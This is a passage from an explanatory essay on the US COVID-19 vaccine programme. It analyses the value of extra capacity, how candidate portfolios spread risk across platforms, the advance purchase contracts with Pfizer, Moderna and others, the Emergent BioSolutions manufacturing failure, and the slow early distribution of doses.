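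They also wrote that the huge value of the capacity in place was "not very sensitive" to their assumptions. This is fair for the total, which fell only from $17.4 trillion to $15.6 trillion when they assumed that every dose does equal good, instead of the first doses doing the most. But the same change raised the value of another billion courses from April from $989 billion to $1,412 billion. That value also depends on how much capacity already exists, and it ranges from $257 billion to $1,940 billion across the cases in the article. Even the lowest value, $257 per course, is more than six times the highest price that governments were paying, so the uncertainty affects how much to build more than whether to build.

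Companies receive very little of this value. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that an extra billion courses would bring in about $30 billion in revenue at $15 a dose. In a later review, *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (2022), Athey, Castillo and colleagues concluded that firms are unlikely to have enough private incentive to build capacity at the scale and speed that would be best for society.

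For the United States alone, Ahuja and colleagues estimated that the capacity they recommended would have completed vaccination in March 2021, four months sooner than the actual investments would, a gain worth another $167 billion, or about $42 billion a month. This is much lower than the $800 billion a month implied by the $16 trillion estimate, partly because the most vulnerable people would already have had their doses by then and because the researchers assumed that treatments and other measures would have removed half the harm before a vaccine arrived. They later called that assumption too optimistic, since infections were at a record high in December 2020.

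### Why each extra candidate adds less

At $42 billion a month, the break-even rule would justify spending up to $54 billion on a single candidate that has a 30 percent chance of working and could save three months. Backing only that candidate would still leave a 70 percent chance of having no vaccine. Spending some of the money on other candidates lowers that risk, but each one adds less than the one before, because it matters most when all the others have failed.

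The benefit of adding candidates shrinks faster when they are likely to fail together. Suppose a platform works with probability 0.6, and each candidate on a working platform independently succeeds with probability 0.5. Each candidate then has a 30 percent chance of success, but if the platform fails, all the candidates on it fail. Six candidates on one platform therefore have a 59 percent chance of producing at least one success (0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁶)).

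| Number of candidates | All on one platform | Spread over three platforms | Completely independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 53% | 66% | 66% |
| 4 | 56% | 73% | 76% |
| 5 | 58% | 79% | 83% |
| 6 | 59% | 83% | 88% |

Backing one candidate on each of three platforms gives a better chance of a vaccine than backing six on one platform, at half the cost. The chance of success on a single platform can't exceed 60 percent, however many candidates use it. With two candidates on each of three platforms, each platform has a 45 percent chance of producing a vaccine, so the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.55³, or 83 percent.

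The break-even rule also applies to the last candidate added. Suppose it again costs $1 billion and gains three months, but only if all the others fail. If it is the sixth candidate on a single platform, it adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success, so a month must be worth about $35 billion to justify it. If it is the sixth in a portfolio spread over three platforms, it adds 4.5 points, so a month must be worth about $7 billion. Both values are below the US figure of $42 billion, though the first is only slightly below it.

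This treats one success as enough, which was not true in 2020. No company could make enough doses for everyone quickly, so a second or third successful vaccine still shortened the wait. But extra successes have diminishing returns. As Ahuja and colleagues point out, the time needed to vaccinate a population is its size divided by capacity. Doubling capacity therefore halves the wait, and doubling it again saves only a quarter of the original wait.

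### The portfolio the economists recommended

Ahuja and colleagues built a larger version of this example with more than two layers of risk. In their model, a candidate succeeds only if a COVID-19 vaccine is possible at all, the platform works, the particular type of vaccine within the platform works, and the candidate itself works. Success includes making the vaccine at large scale soon enough to matter.

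They based the odds on historical data and conversations with experts. In August 2020 they gave a 90 percent chance that a vaccine was possible and an 80 percent chance that each type within a platform would work. They put the chance that the platform would work at 80 percent for viral vectors and older technologies such as protein vaccines, 60 percent for mRNA and 40 percent for DNA. Each candidate's own chance ranged from 14 percent before human trials to 50 percent in phase 3. An mRNA vaccine in phase 3 therefore had a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 22 percent. A viral-vector vaccine at the same stage had about 29 percent, and a DNA vaccine still in animal testing had 4 percent.

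With these odds, a gain of three months and a price of $10 per course of yearly capacity, the best US portfolio contained 27 candidates. The government would pay for capacity to make 462 million courses a month, more than enough for the whole population, because the authors expected only about 98 million a month to come from vaccines that worked. This would cost about $55 billion, more than four times the $13 billion the government had committed to the whole effort by the end of 2020.

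With half the budget, the United States would back 18 candidates and still get 84 percent of the expected benefit. The second $28 billion would add about $48 billion in benefits, a much lower return than the first half but still more than its cost.

The authors repeated the calculation with other assumptions. The costs below follow from their figures for capacity and price.

| Assumption changed | US candidates | Capacity (million courses a month) | Cost ($ billion) |
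|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 462 | 55 |
| Early building gains six months instead of three | 30 | 476 | 57 |
| Candidates are half as likely to fail for reasons of their own | 25 | 337 | 40 |
| Similar candidates are more likely to fail together | 30 | 407 | 49 |
| Capacity costs $4 a course | 30 | 790 | 38 |
| Capacity costs $40 a course | 12 | 187 | 90 |

In every case, the recommended spending stays well above what the government spent, but the recommended number of candidates is probably less reliable. The model assumes the same gain of three months for every candidate, including those that had not yet entered human trials, and the authors acknowledge that they left out differences in timing. A vaccine in animal testing in August 2020 was unlikely to be ready at the same time as one in phase 3. The model also counts only the cost of capacity. A real programme must also run a separate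 phase 3 trial for each vaccine, with tens of thousands of volunteers, so a small stake in a 27th candidate would cost much more than the model assumes. Accounting for either timing or trial costs would favour fewer candidates with more capacity each.

### The six that the programme chose

Operation Warp Speed's officials chose candidates in a simpler way. Slaoui and Hepburn (2020) set out the strategy that August in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines*, and GAO lists the officials' three criteria. A candidate needed strong animal data or early human data suggesting it would be safe and effective. With the programme's help, it had to be able to enter phase 3 between July and November 2020 and give results by the end of that year or in the first half of 2021. Its platform had to allow fast manufacturing, and the company had to show that it could reliably make more than 100 million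 doses by mid-2021.

The criteria cover the chance of success, the time gained and the scale of production, so they come close to the break-even rule without putting numbers on it. The timing requirement excluded most of the early candidates in the economists' portfolio. It also explains why the programme backed mRNA vaccines even though they had no track record. A candidate with a 30 percent chance of success that would gain six months is worth as much as one with a 60 percent chance that would gain three. But HHS was funding Janssen and Moderna months before Slaoui and Hepburn published the criteria, so the list may partly describe choices officials had already made.

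Officials planned to use four platforms but announced no candidate on the fourth. That platform was a live virus, engineered to be harmless, that can still copy itself in the body and so produces more of the spike protein. With the invented odds above, two candidates on a fourth platform would have raised the chance of at least one success from 83 to 91 percent. The four platforms did not include inactivated vaccines, which contain the killed virus. Ahuja and colleagues gave this older technology better odds than mRNA, but making these vaccines requires growing large amounts of the coronavirus.

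| Candidate | Platform | Stage at the end of January 2021 | FDA emergency authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | Phase 3 had shown about 95% efficacy | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Phase 3 had shown about 95% efficacy | December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | In phase 3 | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | In phase 3 | None |
| Novavax | Protein subunit | In phase 3 | July 2022 |
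| Sanofi/GSK | Protein subunit | Not yet in phase 3 | None |

The FDA eventually authorized four of the six candidates, including at least one on each platform, but only three came in time for the main vaccination campaign of early 2021. Lack of US authorization did not always mean that a vaccine had failed, since regulators elsewhere had approved AstraZeneca's and it was in use in mass vaccination by February 2021. The Sanofi/GSK candidate missed the programme's own deadline for entering phase 3.

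The clearest scientific failure among well-funded candidates happened outside the programme. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of a vaccine from the University of Queensland. The developers abandoned it after early trials showed that it made people produce antibodies similar to those against HIV, which could cause false positives on standard HIV tests. Ahuja and colleagues had expected several failures like this, but in January 2021 they could name only one.

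### Guessed odds and very large stakes

Their odds look too low in hindsight. Both mRNA vaccines were in phase 3 by August 2020. If they count as the same type, the model's figures give a 32 percent chance that at least one would succeed and an 11 percent chance that both would, as they did. The authors thought they might have underestimated the chance of success or the tendency of similar vaccines to succeed together, or that the world might have been lucky. One pair of successes isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The authors also noted that even the mRNA vaccines only partly met the paper's definition of success, because production fell short of plans. Pfizer delivered only half of the 40 million doses it had projected for 2020.

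Underestimating the odds of success matters less for the decision than one might expect. If the true odds were higher, the case for spending something would be stronger, because each dollar spent at risk would be less likely to be wasted, but a government would need fewer spare factories. In the authors' test, halving the chance that a candidate fails for reasons specific to it cut the recommended US spending from $55 billion to $40 billion.

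A more serious problem is that a crisis on this scale makes almost any spending pass the break-even test, so the test is not much help in choosing between purchases. With a month worth $42 billion and three months to gain, it would allow about $5 billion for the DNA vaccine in animal testing, which had a 4 percent chance. The sum is large because V is large, but the value of m is doubtful, since paying early for a factory is unlikely to have brought that vaccine forward by three months when approval was so far away.

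The economists had also been advising governments to spend more, so they were partly judging their own advice. Alex Tabarrok, one of them, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that governments had spent trillions on economic support and "maybe $20 billion or so on vaccines, far too little". The comparison is reasonable because Castillo and colleagues cite an estimate that governments were spending about $1.5 trillion a month on support. A vaccine that let them stop slightly sooner could therefore pay for itself in public savings, even without counting the value of lives saved.

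That argument works only if more money produces more vaccine. In 2020, many experts in industry and international organizations believed there were hard limits on how much capacity anyone could add in time. If they were right, a rich country that spent more would mostly have got its doses sooner by making others wait longer, and the world would have gained much less than the buyer. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that worldwide net benefits are about twice as large when supply can expand easily. They noted that capacity at the end of 2020 was higher than early forecasts, which suggests that money did help. But in January and February 2021 the world's factories were producing only 0.5 to 0.7 billion courses a year, far below the 3 billion that Castillo and colleagues had taken as their baseline.

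## Buying factories and doses before the results

A government can commit money to a vaccine before the trial results in three ways. It can pay for development, which covers the trials and adapting the laboratory process for industrial production. It can pay for capacity by equipping a factory or reserving time in one. Or it can order doses and pay only after the regulator authorizes them. Operation Warp Speed used all three, in a different combination for each company, and that combination determined who would lose money if a vaccine failed.

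### What Pfizer and Moderna signed

All six companies had an *advance purchase agreement*, a contract to buy a product before anyone has shown that it works. Pfizer agreed in July 2020 to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 a dose. The government gave Pfizer no money for development. According to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), the government owed nothing until the FDA authorized the vaccine and the doses arrived. If Pfizer had given up on the vaccine because of bad safety or efficacy data, the government could have ended the deal within 30 days at no cost.

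Moderna got money much earlier. The HHS award of April 2020, which GAO values at $430 million rather than the announced maximum of $483 million, paid for its trials and for scaling up production. In August the Department of Defense ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each, plus a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by 31 January 2021. The FDA authorized it six weeks before that deadline. The department paid Moderna as it reached agreed milestones, without waiting for authorization. If the FDA had refused, the department could have cancelled the contract, but by then it would probably have paid much of the money.

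| Company | Date of first order | Price of first 100 million doses ($ billion) | When the government paid | Doses ordered by April 2021 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July 2020 | 1.95 | On delivery, after authorization | 300 |
| Moderna | August 2020 | 1.2 | At milestones | 300 |
| Janssen | August 2020 | 1.0 | At milestones | 100 |
| AstraZeneca | October 2020 | 1.2 | At milestones | 300 |
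| Novavax | July 2020 | 1.6 | At milestones | 100 |
| Sanofi/GSK | July 2020 | 1.8 | At milestones | 100 |

If the government cancelled one of the last four orders, it would generally owe the company for the work already done. Janssen, for example, would have received the full price of finished but undelivered doses and part of the price of unfinished ones.

The first 100 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna cost about the same, though the deals look very different. The government paid Moderna $15.25 a dose including the bonus, and the development award adds $4.30 a dose. The total is $19.55, almost exactly Pfizer's price.

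Moderna's contract gave the government the option of buying up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each. Officials began negotiating with Pfizer for more doses in December 2020, after its trial had succeeded, and paid about $4 billion for 200 million, or $20 a dose. The same number of doses from Moderna cost about $700 million less, because officials had fixed the price before the results. A buyer can leave an option like Moderna's unused if the vaccine fails, and can get one more easily from a company that needs money.

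### Why one kind of contract would not suit every company

Suppose a company must spend $600 million on a factory before its trial reports. The vaccine has a 30 percent chance of working, and if it works, making 100 million doses costs another $750 million. If the government pays only for authorized doses, the company needs a $2.75 billion order to break even on average, because 30 percent of the $2 billion left after production costs is $600 million. If the government pays for the factory, it can buy the doses at cost, for $750 million.

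| | Government pays for authorized doses only | Government pays for the factory first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the government if the vaccine fails | $0 | $600 million |
| Cost if it works | $2,750 million | $1,350 million |
| Average cost | $825 million | $825 million |

The average cost is the same, so a government that pays before the results doesn't necessarily pay more. It takes over the risk of a loss and gets cheaper doses in return.

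In practice, whether the government does better by promising to buy depends on how confident the company is and whether it has the cash. A company that rates its chances at 60 percent instead of 30 will accept an order worth $1.75 billion, so the government does better by promising to buy. But a company that cannot pay for the factory cannot accept such a promise, however high the price. Pfizer had the money, whereas officials told GAO that interim payments had helped Moderna with its cash flow.

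Paying early also allowed the government to monitor production. The other five companies let officials into their factories, but Pfizer did not have to because it had taken no development money. As a result, officials probably had less warning that Pfizer would deliver only half of the doses it had projected for 2020.

### Agreements outside the usual rules

GAO found that officials used *other transaction agreements* for about $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion committed by the end of 2020. Congress allows certain agencies to make these deals outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal contracts. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiating each term. Moderna's contracts, which followed the ordinary rules, were the main exception among the six companies.

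Defence officials signed most of the agreements, partly because the HHS office for emergency preparedness could use such agreements only for advanced research and development, and partly because HHS had too few contracting staff. The army treated the first 100 million doses of a vaccine as a prototype, and officials could place a follow-on order of the same kind without a competition only after the company had delivered all of them. Pfizer had not yet done so when officials wanted more of its vaccine in December 2020, so they bought the next 200 million doses under ordinary contracts.

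GAO's main criticism was that the public could not see where the money went. Federal agencies recorded $7.2 billion of pandemic agreements in the public database as going to Advanced Technology International, a firm that manages groups of contractors for the government. The firm kept about 0.12 percent, under $9 million, and passed nearly all the rest to five drug companies that the agencies did not name in the database. The three departments that used these agreements for the pandemic also did not correctly label at least $1.6 billion out of $12.5 billion.

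The terms on patents were also weak. The companies had developed most of their technology before the programme began, so the government had no rights to it and generally acquired rights only to production data such as batch records. Every company except Pfizer, five of the six, accepted a clause requiring them to license their vaccine to another manufacturer if they stopped making it or went bankrupt. The clause did not apply if a company had quality problems, could not make as many doses as the government wanted, or raised its price sharply on a later order. Defence officials said that competition between several vaccines would keep prices down, and that teaching another manufacturer to make a vaccine might take longer than buying a different one.

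The type of agreement explains less of both problems than one might expect. Moderna's ordinary contract had the same limited licensing clause, and Pfizer charged $19.50 a dose under the special agreement and about $20 under the ordinary contracts that followed. An ordinary contract can require a company to keep accounts that let officials check its costs, but in these cases it did not produce a visibly better deal.

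Officials defended the agreements mainly by saying that they saved time. The median time from request for proposals to award was 54 days for six vaccine agreements in 2020. In earlier samples, GAO had found medians of nearly ten months for 11 military prototype agreements, which were of the same type, and about nine months for 129 weapons contracts. Since the earlier agreements had been no faster than ordinary contracts, urgency probably accounts for much of the difference, but the samples are too small and varied to be sure.

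The army saved time by adding four of the vaccine orders to an umbrella agreement it had signed in 2016 for military medicine, whose basic terms were already settled. Officials also let Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca begin work under agreements that left open matters such as the total cost or the scope of the trials. They completed the terms in December 2020, two to five months later. This saved time but weakened the government's bargaining position, since it had already committed itself.

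Congress removed another delay, which money could not have shortened, by changing the law. Defence officials normally had to notify Congress 30 days before signing a prototype agreement worth more than $500 million. In 2020 Congress let them give notice after signing, and they did so within a week. Keeping the drug companies' names out of a public database saved none of this time, so that part of the secrecy brought no benefit.

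### From bulk vaccine to filled vials

Large-scale vaccine production starts with making the bulk substance in large reactors. A company that hires a contractor for this must first pass on the process and have the contractor's staff learn to run it in their own building with their own equipment, which is called technology transfer. Workers then fill sterile vials or syringes with the vaccine, a step known as fill-finish. Each batch must pass quality checks before the company can release it.

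Of the six companies, only Pfizer carried out every step for the US market itself.

| Company | Contractors for bulk vaccine | Contractors for filling |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | None | None |
| Moderna | Lonza | Baxter, Catalent |
| Janssen | Emergent BioSolutions, Merck (not yet active) | Catalent, Grand River, Merck (not yet active), PCI |
| AstraZeneca | Emergent BioSolutions | AMRI, PCI |
| Novavax | AGC Biologics, Fuji | Jubilant HollisterStier, Par |
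| Sanofi/GSK | Fuji | Not yet started |

By March 2021 the programme had spread its risk across three platforms, but the two viral-vector vaccines depended on the same contractor for bulk vaccine, as did the two protein vaccines. Vaccines that share a contractor can fail together, just as vaccines on the same platform can. This weakness was easy to miss in a list of six companies.

The slowest production step limits how many doses a company can release. A company with enough reactors for 12 million doses a week but enough filling lines for only 8 million can release 8 million, and another reactor would not increase that. Filling was a likely bottleneck. Experts told GAO that most of the world's vaccine capacity was already in use before the pandemic, and three industry groups reported a shortage of plants that could fill vials.

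Officials therefore spent money throughout the supply chain. Catalent, which filled vials for Moderna and Janssen, was adding a filling line with government help, and Pfizer was adding two lines at one of its plants. The US Army Corps of Engineers oversaw seven agreements to expand capacity, including some with makers of glass vials and of the liquid used to grow cells. When filling capacity was short, authorized vaccines got priority.

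### Waiting for supplies and staff

Staff at one factory told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that, before the pandemic, had usually been ready to ship within a week. They had trouble getting supplies such as certain chemicals and the disposable bags that line reactors. A missing bag can hold up a production line that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The government's main tool was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets federal agencies put a priority rating on a contract. The supplier must then fill that order before any unrated one. By December 2020 officials had placed ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies, and by spring 2021 all six vaccines had priority. Most of the companies reported that in March 2021 supply shortages were no longer holding up their production, and they generally credited the ratings with keeping them supplied.

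A rating changes the order of the queue but does not make the supplier produce more. According to information from the programme's officials, the ratings were beginning to crowd out makers of other life-saving medicines and of the seasonal flu vaccine. Janssen warned that they might also lead companies to stockpile unnecessarily for fear of losing their place. HHS replied that the main cause of the shortages was worldwide demand from companies trying to make vaccine for more than 7 billion people. That is probably right, but it does not remove the harm to patients who needed the other medicines.

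Expanding supply was slower and more vulnerable to accidents. At least one raw material came from only a few places, most of them abroad. A fire at an American plant delayed deliveries of the material by 4 to 10 weeks, and an explosion at a foreign plant forced the supplier to move production to another country. Vaccine makers had enough in stock to carry on. Buying such materials early can protect a programme against these accidents fairly cheaply, because the materials cost little compared with the factory that uses them.

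Money helped least with staff shortages. Factories needed people with experience running a regulated process, and managers were especially hard to find. The government sped up visas for foreign technicians who came to install and test equipment, and arranged for the Department of Defense to lend 16 people to two factories as quality control staff until the factories could hire their own.

### Doses promised and doses released

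At the programme's launch in May 2020, Slaoui forecast a few hundred million doses by the end of the year. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million, which GAO calculated as 32 percent of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to supply by 31 March. Slaoui's forecast was badly wrong, but the 32 percent makes progress look worse than it was, because the companies still had two months to supply the rest.

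Factories increase output gradually, so a company on schedule will deliver most of its doses near the end. Pfizer and Moderna released about 8 million doses a week between December and the middle of February. From 22 February to 29 March the weekly average, including Janssen's vaccine, was 24 million, which brought the total to 226 million. The government had been shipping only about 1.2 million Janssen doses a week, so Pfizer and Moderna very probably met their March target. At 24 million a week, the total would have passed 300 million around 20 April, nearly four months after Slaoui's date.

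Factories were only part of the reason. AstraZeneca's and Janssen's vaccines were still in trials at the end of January, and the companies could not release the doses they had made until the FDA authorized them. Officials also told GAO that they could not reliably project supply more than about three weeks ahead, because a process that often depends on growing living material is hard to predict, yet Slaoui was forecasting more than seven months ahead. GAO had found that during the 2009 flu pandemic, vaccine arriving later than the public expected damaged the government's credibility, and a vaguer forecast in 2020 would have reduced that risk with no downside.

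### Emergent BioSolutions

The largest manufacturing failure happened at Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore factory, which made bulk vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca. Between March 2020 and February 2022, Emergent discarded enough of the two vaccines' main ingredient for up to 400 million doses because of contamination, equipment failures and employee mistakes, Good Morning America reported. The government had ordered about that many doses from the two companies together. Emergent discarded about 240 million doses' worth in late 2020 and early 2021, before the public knew of any problem, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*. The company and US officials had previously disclosed only 85 million.

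The losses wasted time as well as money. Maryland Matters' *Congressional Report* puts the number of Janssen doses destroyed at about 30 million in December 2020 and another 30 million in March and April 2021. Janssen's vaccine needs only one dose, so 30 million doses would have protected as many people as 60 million doses of Pfizer's or Moderna's. In March, the country took about two and a half weeks to produce 60 million doses. The real delay was probably shorter, because workers would still have had to put the bulk vaccine into vials, and filling lines were scarce.

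The spring supply plan also relied on Janssen's vaccine. Officials expected to have enough doses for 287 million people by the end of May, including Janssen doses for 87 million. Without Janssen's, there would have been enough for only 200 million of the country's about 265 million adults. The FDA shut the factory down in April. Its inspectors had made nine observations about cross-contamination, untrained employees and poorly designed and maintained buildings, BioWorld reported. The plant still had no FDA approval to supply the US market, so the Janssen doses already in use must have come from elsewhere.

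None of the contaminated vaccine reached the public, according to Medical Xpress (2022). HHS's distinction between financial and product risk held here only because quality checks and FDA inspectors blocked the vaccine's release.

Much of the evidence about what went wrong comes from Democratic staff in the House of Representatives investigating a contract that a Republican administration had awarded. But they drew on Emergent's own emails and documents, and the FDA's inspection is consistent with their account. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) noted that the government had chosen Emergent despite its history of serious deficiencies. Emergent's executives had privately raised urgent quality concerns before production began, while expressing confidence in public. Inexperienced staff and high turnover contributed to the contamination, according to an Associated Press story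 in KFF Health News, *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*. When FDA inspectors visited in February 2021, the company did not tell them about the problems. Six weeks later, it informed federal officials that it had contaminated 15 million doses.

Emergent's factory was one of the plants using borrowed military quality control staff during this time. Officials extended the staff's stay from mid-February to mid-April because the company still had not hired enough of its own. The borrowed staff were filling the company's vacancies, not inspecting the factory for the government.

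Paying for capacity made matters worse. Under its May 2020 contract, Emergent charged the government $27 million a month in reservation fees, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found, and the company was paid while it destroyed millions of doses. A company that collects a fee for keeping a factory available has much less reason to worry about bad batches than one paid only on delivery, unless the contract ties the fee to passing inspections. The Biden administration eventually cancelled the contract because the company failed to meet quality standards.

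Reserving the factory was defensible in May 2020, when spare capacity was very scarce and a flawed plant may have looked better than none. Officials running a rushed programme should also expect to throw away some batches while workers learn a new process. But they could have tied the monthly fee to results, sent independent inspectors as soon as the first large batches failed, and looked for a second plant for one of the two vaccines in 2020. Merck's factories, which later joined Janssen's network, were still not active in March 2021.

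### Vaccines that Americans hardly used

By April 2021 the government had ordered enough vaccine for about 650 million people, roughly two and a half times the adult population. The Pfizer and Moderna orders alone would have covered 300 million people. Another 500 million doses were to come from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi/GSK, whose vaccines did not receive FDA authorization in time for the main campaign.

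The first orders from these three companies came to $4.6 billion. The loss was probably smaller, since the government could cancel and pay only for work done, and Sanofi and GSK had put off large-scale manufacturing after disappointing early trial results. But the figure leaves out separate development money and a later contract for 200 million more AstraZeneca doses. Ahuja and colleagues' estimates imply that gaining a month was worth $42 billion in the United States, so $4.6 billion is worth a little over three days. The orders made sense in 2020 if, on average across the possible outcomes, they would bring the end of vaccination forward by more than that. Some losses were to be expected from ordering early, since nobody knew until November whether any vaccine would work.

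Novavax's delay was a different kind of failure. The government ordered its vaccine in July 2020. On 2 February 2021 the company was running phase 3 trials but had not finished scaling up its manufacturing process and proving that it was reliable. By late March it had announced final results from its British trial. Manufacturing was therefore still holding up the vaccine, which the early funding was meant to prevent. Paying a company early lets it start sooner, but it still has to solve the technical problems, and some take longer than the trial.

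Once two vaccines had succeeded, officials could have reconsidered the others. Defence officials told GAO that the agreements let them change how much they relied on each company as they learned more. Yet in March 2021 AstraZeneca was running at full capacity in the United States, although it had not applied for an authorization there and the government expected enough of the other vaccines for every adult within about two months. The doses could still protect people in countries that had approved the vaccine, but AstraZeneca also kept its priority for scarce materials while makers of flu vaccine and other medicines waited.

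## Moving doses from the factory to the clinic

By 30 December 2020, just over two weeks after the first public vaccinations, hospitals and clinics had received about 12.4 million doses and given 2.8 million of them, according to GAO. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year. Slow production was part of the reason they fell short, but hospitals and clinics had also used less than a quarter of the doses they had. By April, vaccinators were giving about 3 million doses a day.

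### How a dose reached a patient

Each week the federal government limited how many doses each of 64 jurisdictions could order, in proportion to its adult population. The jurisdictions were the states and territories, Washington, D.C., and a few large cities. Hospitals, pharmacies and clinics placed orders with their state, which approved them up to its limit. Pfizer shipped its vaccine straight to these sites, and McKesson, a drug wholesaler, shipped Moderna's. Vaccinators had 72 hours to report each injection.

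Pfizer's vaccine was hard for small sites to handle. In February 2021 the smallest shipment was 1,170 doses, compared with 100 for Moderna. A site without an ultra-cold freezer could keep the shipping box topped up with dry ice or move the vials to a refrigerator, where they lasted five days. To use a whole shipment in that time, it would have to vaccinate 234 people a day. Large hospital systems could manage that, but for rural areas some states took delivery at a central depot and split the shipments into smaller lots.

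The shipping itself went well. Programme staff rehearsed it every week with the states and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and deliveries of each vaccine began within 24 hours of its authorization. By Perna's own figures, more than 99 percent of deliveries had succeeded by late February. Severe weather that month delayed about 6 million doses, three days' supply. Most of the complaints GAO published from state and local officials were about not knowing how many doses would come or when, and none was about spoiled vaccine.

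Care homes had a separate arrangement because many residents could not travel. CDC recruited pharmacy companies, chiefly CVS and Walgreens, to send teams to each home three times. The visits began in the week of 21 December, and by mid-February the two chains had finished the first round at more than 60,000 homes. The doses came out of the states' allocations, so those for a visit booked for late January could count as delivered weeks before anyone used them.

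### Doses delivered and doses given

The figures below come from CDC's counts. MDedge's *2.1 Million COVID Vaccine Doses Given in U.S* reported the earliest figures, Law360's *Watchdog 'Deeply Troubled' By Gaps In Feds' Vaccine Rollout* (2021) reported those for mid-January, and GAO reported those for 30 December and 27 March. The late January row is from an interview with Slaoui, Pulitzer Center's *Proud of Vaccine Success, Warp Speed's Ex–Science Head Talks Politics* (2021).

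| Date | Doses delivered (millions) | Doses given (millions) | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2020 | 11.4 | 2.1 | 18% |
| 30 December 2020 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 23% |
| 14 January 2021 | 30.6 | 11.1 | 36% |
| 26 January 2021 | 41 | About 20 | About half |
| 27 March 2021 | 180.6 | 147.8 | 82% |

Daily doses peaked in April, according to GAO's *HHS Agencies' Planned Reviews of Vaccine Distribution and Communication Efforts* (2021). Vaccinators gave 100 million doses between 19 March and 21 April, an average of 3 million a day, so the peak must have been higher.

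Officials changed how they described the 2020 goal as the year ended. American Oversight's *Challenges in U.S. Vaccine Distribution* (2021) reports that in November Alex Azar, the health secretary, spoke of 40 million doses being available by the end of December, and that officials later amended this to 20 million doses distributed. The two figures may describe the same plan, since officials intended to hold back a second dose for each person. Daily Times reported that on 4 December Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, said vaccinating 20 million Americans by the end of the year was realistic. When that did not happen, an HHS spokesperson pointed out that the government had allocated 20 million first doses, some of which would ship in January. Perna later told the Senate that the operation had delivered more than 20 million doses by the end of 2020. The CDC's count is much lower, so he was probably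 including doses that had not yet left the warehouse.

The country fell 17.2 million people short of the goal. Doses that had not arrived accounted for about 7.6 million of the shortfall, and doses that had arrived but had not yet been used, or reported as used, accounted for the other 9.6 million. Even if clinics had used every dose they received, the country would have missed the goal by more than a third.

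The share of delivered doses that had been injected makes the early weeks look worse than they were. When deliveries grow quickly, much of the vaccine has only just arrived, so the share is low even if clinics work at a steady pace. The delay between delivery and injection is a fairer measure. Vaccinators had given 11.1 million doses by 14 January, and the states had received about that many by 28 December, so the delay was roughly 17 days. By 27 March the unused stock equalled about 11 days of deliveries. Reports could take four or five days to reach CDC, so the true delays were shorter.

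### What slowed the first weeks

State officials learned their allocations only a week ahead, and the numbers were unreliable. In the second week of Pfizer deliveries, 51 of the 55 jurisdictions with data received an allocation more than 25 percent smaller than in the first. Moderna's second allocation was about 65 percent smaller than its first in almost all of them. A programme official explained that less Pfizer vaccine was available than officials had first understood. Clinics have to cancel appointments when doses don't arrive, so a careful manager will probably book fewer people than the clinic could vaccinate. Many local health departments did not know what to expect, because the federal government had planned mainly with the states.

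The government's policy of holding back second doses also reduced deliveries. Suppose companies release 8 million doses a week, about the average until mid-February, and people get their second injection three weeks after the first. If officials reserve a second dose for everyone, 4 million people a week get a first injection, so reaching 24 million takes six weeks. If officials ship every dose immediately, those 24 million people get a first injection within three weeks, and the next three weeks of production supplies their second. The average person is then vaccinated about ten days sooner, but a factory breakdown in the fourth week would leave millions of people waiting for a second dose. Since output was rising, the reserve looks too cautious in hindsight, but in December officials had little evidence that the factories would be reliable.

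Azar announced on 12 January that the government would release its entire supply, and told states to open vaccination to everyone aged 65 and over and to younger people with certain illnesses. States expected larger shipments, but three days later he said there was no stockpile of second doses. Morris (2021), in *Vaccine reserves promised by Trump officials simply aren't there*, wrote that states were left to deal with the resulting chaos. Some governors accused the administration of lying, and Azar called their criticism "completely misleading", according to KFF Health News. Whatever the administration intended, the announcement invited about 28 million people aged 65 to 74 to seek a vaccine that had not arrived.

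Before then, narrow eligibility had caused the opposite problem. CDC's advisers recommended starting with health workers and care home residents, then people aged 75 and over and front-line workers. States did not have to follow this advice, but most began with the first group. Some hospitals did not know whether they were responsible for vaccinating health workers who were not on their staff. A clinic must use a vial of Pfizer's vaccine within six hours of diluting it, so it needs enough eligible people at hand. Still, keeping the first doses for people at high risk was worth some delay.

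Christmas and New Year fell in the first three weeks, and hospitals were short of staff because infections were at a record high. The holidays alone can't explain much of the delay, which was no shorter in late January. Staffing and computer systems are more likely causes. Officials told GAO that they had to hire and train people for clinics and data entry while still treating patients and tracing contacts. Health officials in one state had to add new functions to their data reporting systems. At New Year, states acknowledged their own problems while asking for more federal resources, according to KEYT's *A new year brings same problems with delayed vaccine distribution*.

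Nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributed. GAO's evidence comes from interviews with associations of officials and health workers, who had reason to stress the federal failings. Unpredictable supply and thin staffing probably caused the most problems inside the clinics, and each made the other worse, because understaffed departments have the most trouble rearranging clinics at a week's notice.

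### The dispute over money for the states

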